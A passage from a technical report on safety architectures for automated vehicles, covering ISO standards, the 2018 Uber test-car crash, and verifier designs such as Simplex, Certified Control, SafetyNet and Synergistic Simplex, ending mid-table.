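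Törngren and colleagues distinguish four sources of hazardous events: random hardware faults, systematic faults such as programming errors, performance limitations, and situations outside the vehicle, such as a careless driver nearby. ISO 26262 focuses on the first two. A learned planner mainly adds performance limitations, which appear only in particular situations. Törngren and colleagues note that these limitations will always be present to some degree.

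The problem also exists without machine learning. In *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues analysed an unmanned vehicle that follows road workers along the hard shoulder at up to 6.5 mph. They found cases in which nothing had failed, but somebody could have activated unmanned driving where it was forbidden because the workers' responsibilities were unclear. An analysis limited to functional safety would have left these hazards in place, even with high-quality software and dependable hardware.

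In the car behind the van, the planner's camera and the verifier's might both miss an oncoming motorcycle because of low sun. This could happen even if neither camera is faulty and both components were developed flawlessly to their assigned levels. The ordinary analysis of dependent failures starts from faults, so it could miss this shared cause. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* therefore extends the analysis to technological shortcomings. This matters for both designs, because a D(D) verifier that cannot detect the motorcycle is no better in this situation than a B(D) one.

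### Standards for performance limits and AI

ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, a subject known as *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). Developers look for conditions that could make a working system behave dangerously, such as low sun or worn lane markings, then improve the system or restrict where it may operate. They also have to argue that the dangerous situations they have not discovered are rare enough. ISO 21448 has no equivalent of ISO 26262's integrity levels (ASIL A to D) to divide between components. A company can use decomposition to argue about faults, but it also needs evidence of how often the planner and verifier misjudge real traffic, and how often they do so together. Moller and colleagues object that both standards assume traceable designs and deterministic behaviour, which learned planners often lack.

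The specification ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) addresses machine learning in cars more directly, and includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to developing AI systems. In July 2026, ISO still listed the 2018 edition of ISO 26262's part on decomposition as published, but marked it for revision.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, instead requires a *safety case* (a structured argument supported by evidence) and leaves the architecture to the developer. A company could submit either design, but it would have to justify its claims about learned components and the completeness of its hazard list. An ASIL label on the verifier would be only part of the evidence.

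Outside the car industry, the main reference is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which BSI's catalogue still listed as current in August 2026. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report defines the three technology classes that the draft revision of IEC 61508 draws on. Developers can assess class I with existing safety standards and class II with additional methods. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into class II or III.

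It also grades how a system uses AI. Level A1 covers AI that makes automatic decisions inside a safety-related system, as the planner would in B(D) + B(D). Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. A planner in D(D) + QM(D) fits Level C, because the verifier has to act each time the planner produces a hazardous plan. Level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function.

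This classification is less favourable to the sole-safety-system design than ISO 26262's QM rating. At level C, a class II planner still needs an appropriate set of requirements, and according to the report, no adequate methods are known for a class III planner. The classification also assumes that a level C system learns only during development, so a planner that kept learning on the road would not qualify. The scheme is an example in an advisory document, so a company could depart from it without breaching a requirement.

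The report also warns against verifiers that are too simple. Fixed limits on a learned controller's output can restrict it so much that the machine behaves like the limiter, which removes the benefit of learning. For moving machines, the report suggests limits that depend on the machine's current state and a check that the machine can still reach a safe state.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TS 22440), a successor, became a registered project in May 2024. Part 1 will set requirements, which its predecessor does not, and two further parts will provide guidance and worked examples. The planned scope covers both designs, since it includes conventional safety functions that protect a system controlled by AI and AI inside the safety function.

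## The 2018 Uber test-car death: what happens when layers are switched off

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber, a ride-hailing company, had added its own sensors and driving software. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, and it carried a human operator and a camera that let supervisors check on her. The design nominally had several layers of protection, but that night safety depended almost entirely on the operator, who was looking down towards her phone.

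### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg about 107 metres ahead. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what followed:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
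| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
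| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software recognises an emergency and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | | | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed a little, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

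The sensors tracked Herzberg throughout. The software predicted an object's path from its category and earlier positions but discarded those positions whenever it changed the category, so it failed to work out where Herzberg was going. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

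The system reported no faults during the trip, so this was a performance limitation of the kind ISO 21448 addresses and ISO 26262 does not cover. Uber could have foreseen it, because its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained its operators to deal with people crossing in the middle of a block.

### The layers and their state that night

| Layer | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|
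| Driving software | Tracked Herzberg but did not predict that she would cross | Its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk unless it had classified them steadily |
| Emergency response in the same software | Held back braking for one second, then planned only a gradual slowdown | Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms |
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Off whenever Uber's software was driving | The two systems could interfere with each other |
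| Operator | Looked down for five of the last six seconds | She was distracted, and long periods of supervising automation make people less attentive |
| Second operator | Absent | Uber had moved to one operator per car in autumn 2017 |
| Company supervision | Had not caught her phone use | Supervisors rarely checked the camera recordings |

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this second, but the software did not alert her. If the danger remained, the software braked hard only when braking within those limits could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually,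 even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

Uber's limits on braking mattered as well as the delay. Police found in tests that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, a car travelling at 43 mph stops in about 21 metres, and about 22 metres remained when the software recognised the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, but slowly. If it had braked at once within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

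### Why Uber switched off Volvo's braking

Uber and Volvo both considered their systems incompatible, and Volvo gave Uber a way to turn Volvo's system off automatically. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. The radars used the same frequencies, so either system might misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake controller also had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. If Uber's software steered around an obstacle while Volvo's system braked for it, the car might make a manoeuvre that neither system had planned.

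Uber suppressed braking in its own software to avoid false interventions. Software under development sometimes detects hazards that do not exist, and braking hard for them can cause rear-end collisions. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these 25 followed unnecessary braking, so it is unclear whether false alarms caused them.

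An attentive person can often tell a real hazard from a false one better than immature software can. If Uber could count on such a person in the car, leaving emergencies to her might have been safer than letting two automatic systems send conflicting commands to the brakes. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable from a technical perspective.

Switching off a layer to prevent false interventions also removes its correct ones, so something else has to provide them. Uber's software could not fully replace Volvo's system, because it braked less hard and did not brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision. The operator therefore had to provide the braking that the software did not.

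### What Volvo's system might have done

After the crash, Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, changing her walking speed and crossing angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. It hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

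These results are less conclusive than they look. Volvo was simulating its own product and assumed ideal sensors, which ignores the difficulty of detecting a person in dark clothes at night. In every variation, the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to protect pedestrians. All 20 runs were versions of one event, so the results do not mean that the system would prevent 85% of pedestrian collisions.

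But physical tests support the general finding. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In European safety tests, another Volvo with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph.

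A week after the crash, Amnon Shashua, chief executive of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, tried a rougher test. *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts* (Shashua, 2018) reports that engineers ran Mobileye's software on police video playing on a television monitor, and it detected Herzberg about a second before impact. Shashua had a commercial interest in the result, and a second is less time than Volvo's simulated system had. But the poor video probably made detection harder than it would have been in a real car.

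Volvo's system would therefore probably have prevented the collision or made it much less severe. Still, the simulations tested it as it works in an ordinary Volvo, without a second set of radars or competing brake commands. They show that the layer was worth keeping but do not refute Uber's claim that the two systems could not safely run together.

Uber's later work is better evidence that the conflict between its system and Volvo's was real but that engineers could resolve it. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system's braking command would take priority.

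### The operator as a safety layer

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

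The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight. It described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully because it seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

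Complacency makes it hard to give a human operator credit in a safety analysis. Suppose a new planner makes a tenth as many hazardous plans as the old one, but the operator becomes so used to good driving that she misses five times as large a share of them. The accident rate falls by only half, while an analyst who assumed she was as reliable as before would expect it to fall by nine-tenths. Analysts therefore need to measure the share of hazardous plans she catches again when the planner changes, as they do with a verifier.

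Uber had also removed the person best placed to notice that she was distracted. Until autumn 2017, a second operator sat in the front passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified this task and gave the task to the driver, who had to look away from the road whenever she recorded something. Uber used the change to put more test cars on the road. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators (Fortune, 2019).

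Supervision could have made up for some of this, since every car had a camera facing the operator. But managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

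Each of these decisions looked safer than it was because another layer seemed to remain. Holding back the software's braking seemed acceptable because the operator would take over, and one operator seemed enough because supervisors could check on her. Together, the decisions produced something close to a sole-safety-system design, with the operator as the safety system. Uber had no evidence that she could be reliable enough for that role. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving unit had a technical system safety team but no separate operational safety division and no formal safety plan. This may help explain why nobody assessed the decisions' combined effect.

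### Changes and recommendations

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash. An internal audit recommended an independent system that would brake automatically when a common type of collision was imminent. When testing resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, Uber had made several changes:

- **Volvo's systems:** collision warning and automatic braking stayed on while Uber's software was driving.
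- **Emergency braking:** the software no longer suppressed braking, and it could brake to reduce the force of a collision as well as to prevent one. Uber also let braking build up four times as fast.
- **Prediction:** the software kept an object's earlier positions when its category changed, and allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
- **People:** each car carried two operators, and a new camera system alerted the driver and reported to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.
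- **Organisation:** a new safety department took over operator training and operational safety.

Uber told the NTSB that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. That is encouraging, but tests at 25 mph are of little use for predicting false alarms at 45 mph. Uber also ran newer software on the sensor data from the crash, and it started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Because its developers already knew about this crash, the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a situation they had not anticipated.

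The NTSB's recommendations concerned oversight of testing, not the arrangement of safety layers. The board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to require safety reports from companies that test automated vehicles and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require applications that explain how a company will manage crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review them before granting permits. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It also asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the requests to Uber and the association as closed, but gives no closing date for the two to NHTSA.

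### Would an independent verifier have helped?

The car had no independent verifier in operation, so the crash is not evidence against relying on a well-built one. Uber's emergency response used the same predictions as its planner, so one mistake about where Herzberg was going made both fail. Volvo's system, which had its own radar and camera, came closest to a verifier, but it was switched off.

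A verifier only needed to detect that something would be in the way, not whether Herzberg was a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. But checking which spaces were currently occupied would have helped only from about 1.5 seconds before impact, when she entered the car's lane. To act sooner, a verifier would have had to predict her movement, perhaps from her successive positions alone. It would then also brake for some people who were about to stop at the edge of the lane, since a verifier can seldom give full protection with few false alarms.

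The Volvo simulations do not show that a safety claim could rest on emergency braking alone, either. Even with ideal sensors, the car hit Herzberg in three of the 20 runs, and all 20 covered the same kind of accident.

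## Certified Control: a small verifier as the principal safety mechanism

A car's verifier needs information about what is on the road, and the software that produces it can be as hard to verify as the planner. In 2020 a team from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute proposed Certified Control to avoid this problem. The planner must supply sensor readings as evidence that its next action is safe, and a small verifier only has to check that evidence. The safety claim can then rest on the verifier, the sensors and the actuators, even if neural networks do the driving.

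### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

Certified Control derives from *Simplex*, an architecture that Lui Sha described in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple controller that engineers can assure, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on critical systems and to update control software while it was running. *Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a second controller, based on the older and simpler 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the 747's design.

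The monitor has to switch early enough for the simple controller to succeed. Engineers identify a *recovery region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe, and design the monitor to switch at its edge. Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car travels 10 metres before braking and 33 while braking, so the monitor must switch at least 43 metres from the wall. At 30 metres, the car is already outside the recovery region and the simple controller can no longer prevent a crash.

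The monitor in this example needs the distance to a wall 43 metres ahead. In a standard Simplex design, separate perception software computes that distance from raw sensor data. If this software misses the wall, the simple controller never takes over, however carefully engineers have built it. Perception therefore stays in the trusted base. Simplex works well when the controller is the hardest part to get right, but Chow and colleagues point out that in a self-driving car, perception, which usually relies on large neural networks, is more complicated and error-prone than control.

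The simple controller is also a problem. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Synergistic Redundancy* that nobody had built one that could do everything a self-driving car needs without largely replicating the main driving software. Designers usually settle for a fallback that can only slow down or stop. Researchers still recommend the basic arrangement. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex-style loop around learned controllers because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

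### Three properties that conflict

One obvious remedy is to give the verifier its own, simpler perception. Chow and colleagues found this attractive at first, then concluded that it would not work for cars. They wanted a verifier to have three properties:

- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- **Honest:** it intervenes only when the planner's action is a real risk, so it makes few false interventions.
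- **Sound:** it protects the car in a wide range of typical conditions, and prevents collisions instead of just making them less severe.

To be both honest and sound, a verifier has to interpret the scene well, which takes software too complicated to verify. A verifier with only one of these properties can be verifiable. For example, never letting the car move makes it sound but not honest, while never intervening makes it honest but not sound.

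Snow makes it hard to keep the verifier simple. Snowflakes reflect lidar beams, and software that filters them out would make the verifier much more complex. A simple verifier could instead brake only when more than 10% of the lidar readings show something close, but it would miss a motorcycle that produces fewer such readings. A threshold low enough to catch the motorcycle might make the car brake for snow.

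Automatic emergency braking is not sound. It typically uses radar to detect when a vehicle in front is dangerously close, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) has a different weakness. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, devised it at Mobileye to turn the legal duty of care into exact rules. One rule is not to hit anyone from behind, which requires a following distance of at least

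d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at no more than a during the response time and then brakes at no less than b, and that the front car brakes at no more than B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

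Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The required distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which responds as required whenever the gap becomes too short will never hit the car in front, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than B. Setting B very high makes this assumption more likely to hold but the driving more cautious. With no limit on B, the rear car must treat the front car as stationary, and the required distance grows to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help choose such values.

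The RSS formula is simple enough to check, but the front car's distance and speed come from the autonomous car's full perception system. If perception misses the front car, the verifier has no values to put into the formula. Chow and colleagues therefore think RSS can be honest and sound but not verifiable.

This argument is persuasive for cars, but it is not a proof. A laser scanner on a slow warehouse robot comes much closer to having all three properties, because it is acceptable for the robot to stop for anything. The argument only counts against making an ordinary verifier the sole safety system of a car on a public road. Imperfect verifiers can still provide part of the safety in a layered design, and Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses a verifier that is itself learned.

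### Making the planner supply the evidence

Certified Control relies on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku puzzle. It works as follows:

1. Each sensor adds a cryptographic signature to its readings, so that other software cannot alter or invent them without detection.
2. The planner interprets the readings with any software its developers like, including neural networks, and chooses an action.
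3. The planner sends the verifier a *certificate*. This contains the proposed action, a selection of signed readings that support it and, if needed, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and applies a fixed test to the readings. Engineers have worked out in advance why passing this test means that the action is safe.
5. If the certificate passes, the verifier lets the action through. If not, it blocks the action or substitutes a safer one, such as braking.

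The planner can choose which readings to send, but it cannot forge them. Chow and colleagues intend this to hold even if the planner is malicious. Koopman and colleagues set the same test for leaving a component out of the safety argument.

### The lidar certificate

The simplest certificate supports driving straight ahead. A lidar reading is physical evidence that nothing blocks the straight line between the car and the point that reflected the beam. Enough of these lines, close enough together, show that the lane contains no large obstacle.

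Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in a revised version of *Certified Control*, give three conditions for accepting the certificate:

- **Distance:** every reading comes from at least the car's stopping distance away.
- **Spread:** the readings extend across the lane from side to side and from top to bottom.
- **Density:** no gap between neighbouring readings exceeds a set maximum.

The readings come from different distances, so the verifier first projects them onto an imaginary wall at the stopping distance. Suppose this wall is 96 metres away, the lane is 3.6 metres wide, and the largest permitted gap is 0.9 metres. One row of readings crosses the wall at 0.2, 1.0, 1.8, 2.6 and 3.4 metres from the left edge of the lane. Neighbouring readings are 0.8 metres apart, so the row passes.

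If an obstacle one metre wide stands just in front of the wall, between 1.3 and 2.3 metres from the edge, the beam at 1.8 metres hits it and returns a distance of less than 96 metres. If the planner includes this reading, the certificate fails the distance check. If the planner leaves it out, the neighbouring readings are 1.6 metres apart and the certificate fails the density check. The same reasoning applies vertically, so a valid certificate rules out any obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps.

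This also solves the snow problem, because the planner can leave out readings from scattered snowflakes and still cover the lane with the rest. The verifier needs no snow filter, and it doesn't matter how the planner decided which readings were snow.

Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the checking code meets its specification. For rows of up to about 100 readings, they also used an automatic theorem prover to confirm the geometrical step, that any object wider than the largest gap must block a reading. The check is therefore a plausible candidate for the simple, possibly perfect channel that Littlewood and Rushby looked for, but the lidar that supplies its data is not.

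### Tests on a model car

Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale car with a lidar and a camera. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The planner filtered out the confetti, and the verifier accepted the certificate when there was enough room ahead. They then altered the planner so that it wrongly discarded readings from thin obstacles (plastic cables representing fallen branches). The verifier rejected the certificate because the missing readings left gaps.

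The verifier had 82 lines of code and the planner's side had 2,231, a ratio of 27 to 1. All but 167 of the planner's lines came from general-purpose libraries, so the ratio may overstate the difference. But the planner used no machine learning, and the software in a real self-driving car is far larger. In the revised version, the planner also sorts the readings, which reduces the verifier to 32 lines.

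A typical lidar certificate was about 3 kilobytes, and the verifier checked it in tens of milliseconds. The prototype did not sign its lidar readings, but Jackson and colleagues measured how long signing would take. Signing and verifying 100 readings took 1.4 milliseconds with a secret shared between the lidar and the verifier, and about half a second with RSA, a common public-key method. They also assumed that the car was always travelling at top speed, because it could not measure its speed accurately. A full-sized car would need a trustworthy speed sensor, or its verifier would have to assume top speed even in slow traffic.

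Lane lines are harder to certify. The planner sends the verifier a camera image and the positions of the lines it found. The verifier checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then looks for matching bright edges in the image. Chow and colleagues ran this check on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It caught several cases in which openpilot had misplaced the lines, though openpilot corrected the error within a few seconds each time. On the model car, the verifier rejected every set of false lines made with coloured tape.

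The lane check averaged 180 milliseconds on a laptop, almost twice the 100 milliseconds that Moller and colleagues cite as a car's maximum response time. Its 325 lines of code have not been proved correct. The check evidently can work, but the tests have no published error rates for either certificate, so nobody knows how reliable it would be in traffic.

The team also considered cars that had swerved towards concrete barriers, presumably because a band of sunlight looked like a lane line. They designed a certificate that adds lidar readings from the supposed lines, so that the verifier can check that they lie on the ground. The verifier rejected a strip of tape that was on a raised platform but looked like a normal lane line to the camera. But the planner calculated where the ground was and supplied no evidence for it, so this calculation became part of the trusted base.

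### What a valid certificate leaves open

The lidar certificate shows only the size and shape of what is ahead. A paper bag and a fallen rock can block the same readings, so the verifier has to reject the certificate in both cases. Braking hard for a bag is a false intervention, so the verifier is not completely "honest", in the sense of intervening only when necessary.

It is not completely sound either. One setting that Chow and colleagues describe would rule out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph, it would rule out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide, which includes a car but not a motorcycle. A stricter setting requires more readings and proportionally more checking time. The barrier at a car park entrance can also lie between two of the lidar's 16 scan rows, where no setting will detect it.

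Lane lines fail the camera check when they are faded or hidden by queuing traffic. Chow and colleagues reply that the certificate merely exposes how weak the evidence for the lane was, and that a designer willing to rely on faint lines can relax the test. That is fair, but relaxing the test also makes it easier for false lines to pass.

The sensors and actuators stay in the trusted base. A signature proves which sensor a reading came from, not that the reading is correct, so the verifier will accept signed readings from a faulty lidar that reports a clear road.

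Each certificate also describes a single moment, so in the Uber crash it could not have shown that Elaine Herzberg was going to cross the car's path. Chow and colleagues suggest that certificates could include RSS rules for crossing traffic, but they did not build one with those rules.

The planner's quality also matters. If a bug prevents it from assembling a good certificate, the verifier intervenes even though the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues concede that this is a problem when interventions are themselves risky, as sudden braking on a motorway is. A safety argument that gives the planner no credit for avoiding obstacles may therefore still need evidence that the planner seldom causes unnecessary stops.

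Some planners may not suit this design. Chow and colleagues assume that the planner's decisions have a logical justification, whereas an end-to-end network maps sensor data to steering without necessarily producing one. Designers could write a separate program to assemble the certificates, since the verifier does not depend on where they come from, but that program might often fail to find evidence for the network's proposals.

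### Certificates for railway signals

*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applies the approach to trains. A neural network detects three similar signs in a shunting yard, one of which means stop while the others allow a train to pass. A verifier then checks each detection for two half-circles of similar size at the expected angle. On 28,283 generated images, three versions of the network each made between 3,545 and 5,944 false detections, and the verifier accepted no more than three from any version. It also rejected some correct detections, which reduced the share of signs found by the smallest network from 58% to 50%.

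A later experiment shows how such rejections can cause harm. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues combined the certificate checker with a safety shield, which stopped the train if the network found no signal where a map showed one. In 500 simulations of each arrangement, 82.8% of runs were safe with the shield alone, but only 63.0% were safe with the checker added. In some runs a signal allowed the train to proceed and then changed back to stop. The shield no longer applied at that point, so the train could run past the stop signal if the checker rejected the network's correct detection of it. Exempting stop signals from the check raised the share of safe runs to 80.4%.

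A rejected certificate makes the model car stop, but on the simulated train, rejecting a stop signal removed a reason to stop. Certificates therefore suit claims that it is safe to proceed, and designers should not require one before the machine may stop. The train experiment also shows that an extra layer can make a system less safe, even when the layer removes every false detection, as its designers intended.

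### SafetyNet: rules behind a learned planner

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) took a more conventional approach at Woven Planet, Toyota's self-driving subsidiary. They trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a layer of hand-written rules to check its trajectories. The layer rejects a trajectory that the car could not physically follow, that breaks certain traffic laws, or that comes too close to where other road users are likely to be. It then generates alternatives, such as keeping a steady speed, following at a distance or making an emergency stop, and selects the acceptable one closest to the planner's proposal.

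They simulated driving with and without the rules:

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Excessively slow driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The rules prevented 95% of the collisions, but they also led to 29.5% more cases in which the car fell well behind the recorded human driver. Uncomfortable braking became much rarer, so a verifier does not always make the ride rougher.

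Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with human safety drivers. The rule-based layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the combination can handle real streets, but 150 miles is too short to measure an accident rate, because even at the simulated rate they would have expected fewer than one collision.

The planner and the rules used the same perception system and map, so if perception missed a pedestrian, that pedestrian would be absent from the input to both. The simulation could not measure this risk because it treated the recorded perception output as correct. The 95% is therefore an estimate of how well the rules catch planning mistakes when perception is right.

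Vitelli and colleagues' claim that the rules make it safe to deploy even immature planners is too strong for a car without a safety driver. They base it on collisions staying near zero when they trained the planner on much less data. But even with the fully trained planner, there were 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, or about one every 217 miles, although they counted any approach within 5 centimetres as a collision. In one simulated failure, the planner had brought the car close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could not restore a comfortable distance.

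### Synergistic Simplex: when a verifier may use learned outputs

Sha and others have since developed a version of Simplex that covers perception. Its verifier uses a conventional lidar algorithm, which is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b. The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, the verifier would detect a box 0.6 metres high up to 40 metres away. The car would have to drive slowly enough to stop within 40 metres.

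This verifier cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it may stop the car for something harmless in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces such stops by letting the verifier use the planner's learned lane detection. The verifier then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest.

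Safety standards normally keep unverified outputs out of a safety system. Bansal and colleagues allow or forbid them according to how each learned function relates to the one that the verifier guards, here obstacle detection:

- **Independent functions are allowed.** Lane detection neither uses the output of obstacle detection nor supplies any input to it.
- **Functions that feed obstacle detection are forbidden.** A mistake in shared preprocessing, for example, could make both the learned detector and the verifier miss an obstacle.
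- **Functions that use the results of obstacle detection are excluded for now.** Using them would create a loop that the safety proof does not cover.

Under these conditions, the verifier still prevents an accident if only obstacle detection fails. The guarantee also assumes working sensors, correct lane detection, a speed below the safe maximum, and obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover crossing pedestrians or oncoming traffic.

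If lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, a verifier that uses lane data is less safe than one that ignores it. Suppose a lane fault alone causes an unsafe action 20% of the time, an unguarded obstacle fault does so 90% of the time, and a lane fault causes the verifier to err half the time. With both faults, the formulas from Bansal and colleagues give a 20% chance of an unsafe action if the verifier ignores lane data, 56% if it uses the data, and 92% with no verifier. They call the added risk marginal, but that depends on how often the two faults coincide. Both functions use the same camera and lidar data, so low sun could impair both even though neither depends on the other's output.

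They tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs of each arrangement. When the planner missed an obstacle in its own lane, the car crashed in every run without a verifier and in none with one. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car never crashed, but it finished only one run in ten with the older verifier, compared with seven when the verifier had lane data. In a separate test, the verifier sent the obstacles' positions to a different planner so it could choose a new path, much as Mehmed and colleagues proposed, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. All these tests used faults in obstacle detection, and none included a lane fault, which is where the new design adds risk.

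Bansal and colleagues compared a forerunner of Synergistic Simplex with Certified Control in a 2022 paper. Their verifier runs alongside the planner and can warn it of a missed obstacle before it chooses a path, whereas a certificate arrives only after the planner has decided. They also treated unnecessary interventions as a matter of performance, not safety, although braking without need can endanger the driver behind. But they accepted that their design could include certificate checking. A lane certificate would suit Synergistic Simplex, because the verifier could then check the learned lane lines against the camera image before using them to decide that an obstacle can be ignored.

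## A simulation in which a better planner made the car less safe

Developers may retrain a car's planner many times without changing its verifier. Terrosi and colleagues point out that the verifier's coverage can still change, because it depends on the planner. They argue that developers therefore can't keep the safety argument current by measuring coverage once, measuring the planner's rate of hazardous plans after each update, and multiplying that rate by (1 − coverage). They tested this shortcut on a simulated car and found a case in which a safer planner made the car crash more often.

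### Coverage is an average over kinds of hazard

Suppose a planner sometimes brakes too late behind stopped traffic and sometimes turns across the path of a cyclist. The verifier prevents 90% of the collisions that would follow from late braking, but only 10% of those that would follow from the turns, because the cyclist comes from the side. The table compares the original planner with two possible updates over 100,000 hours of driving.

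| | Original planner | Update that fixes late braking | Update that fixes late braking but adds bad turns |
|---|---|---|---|
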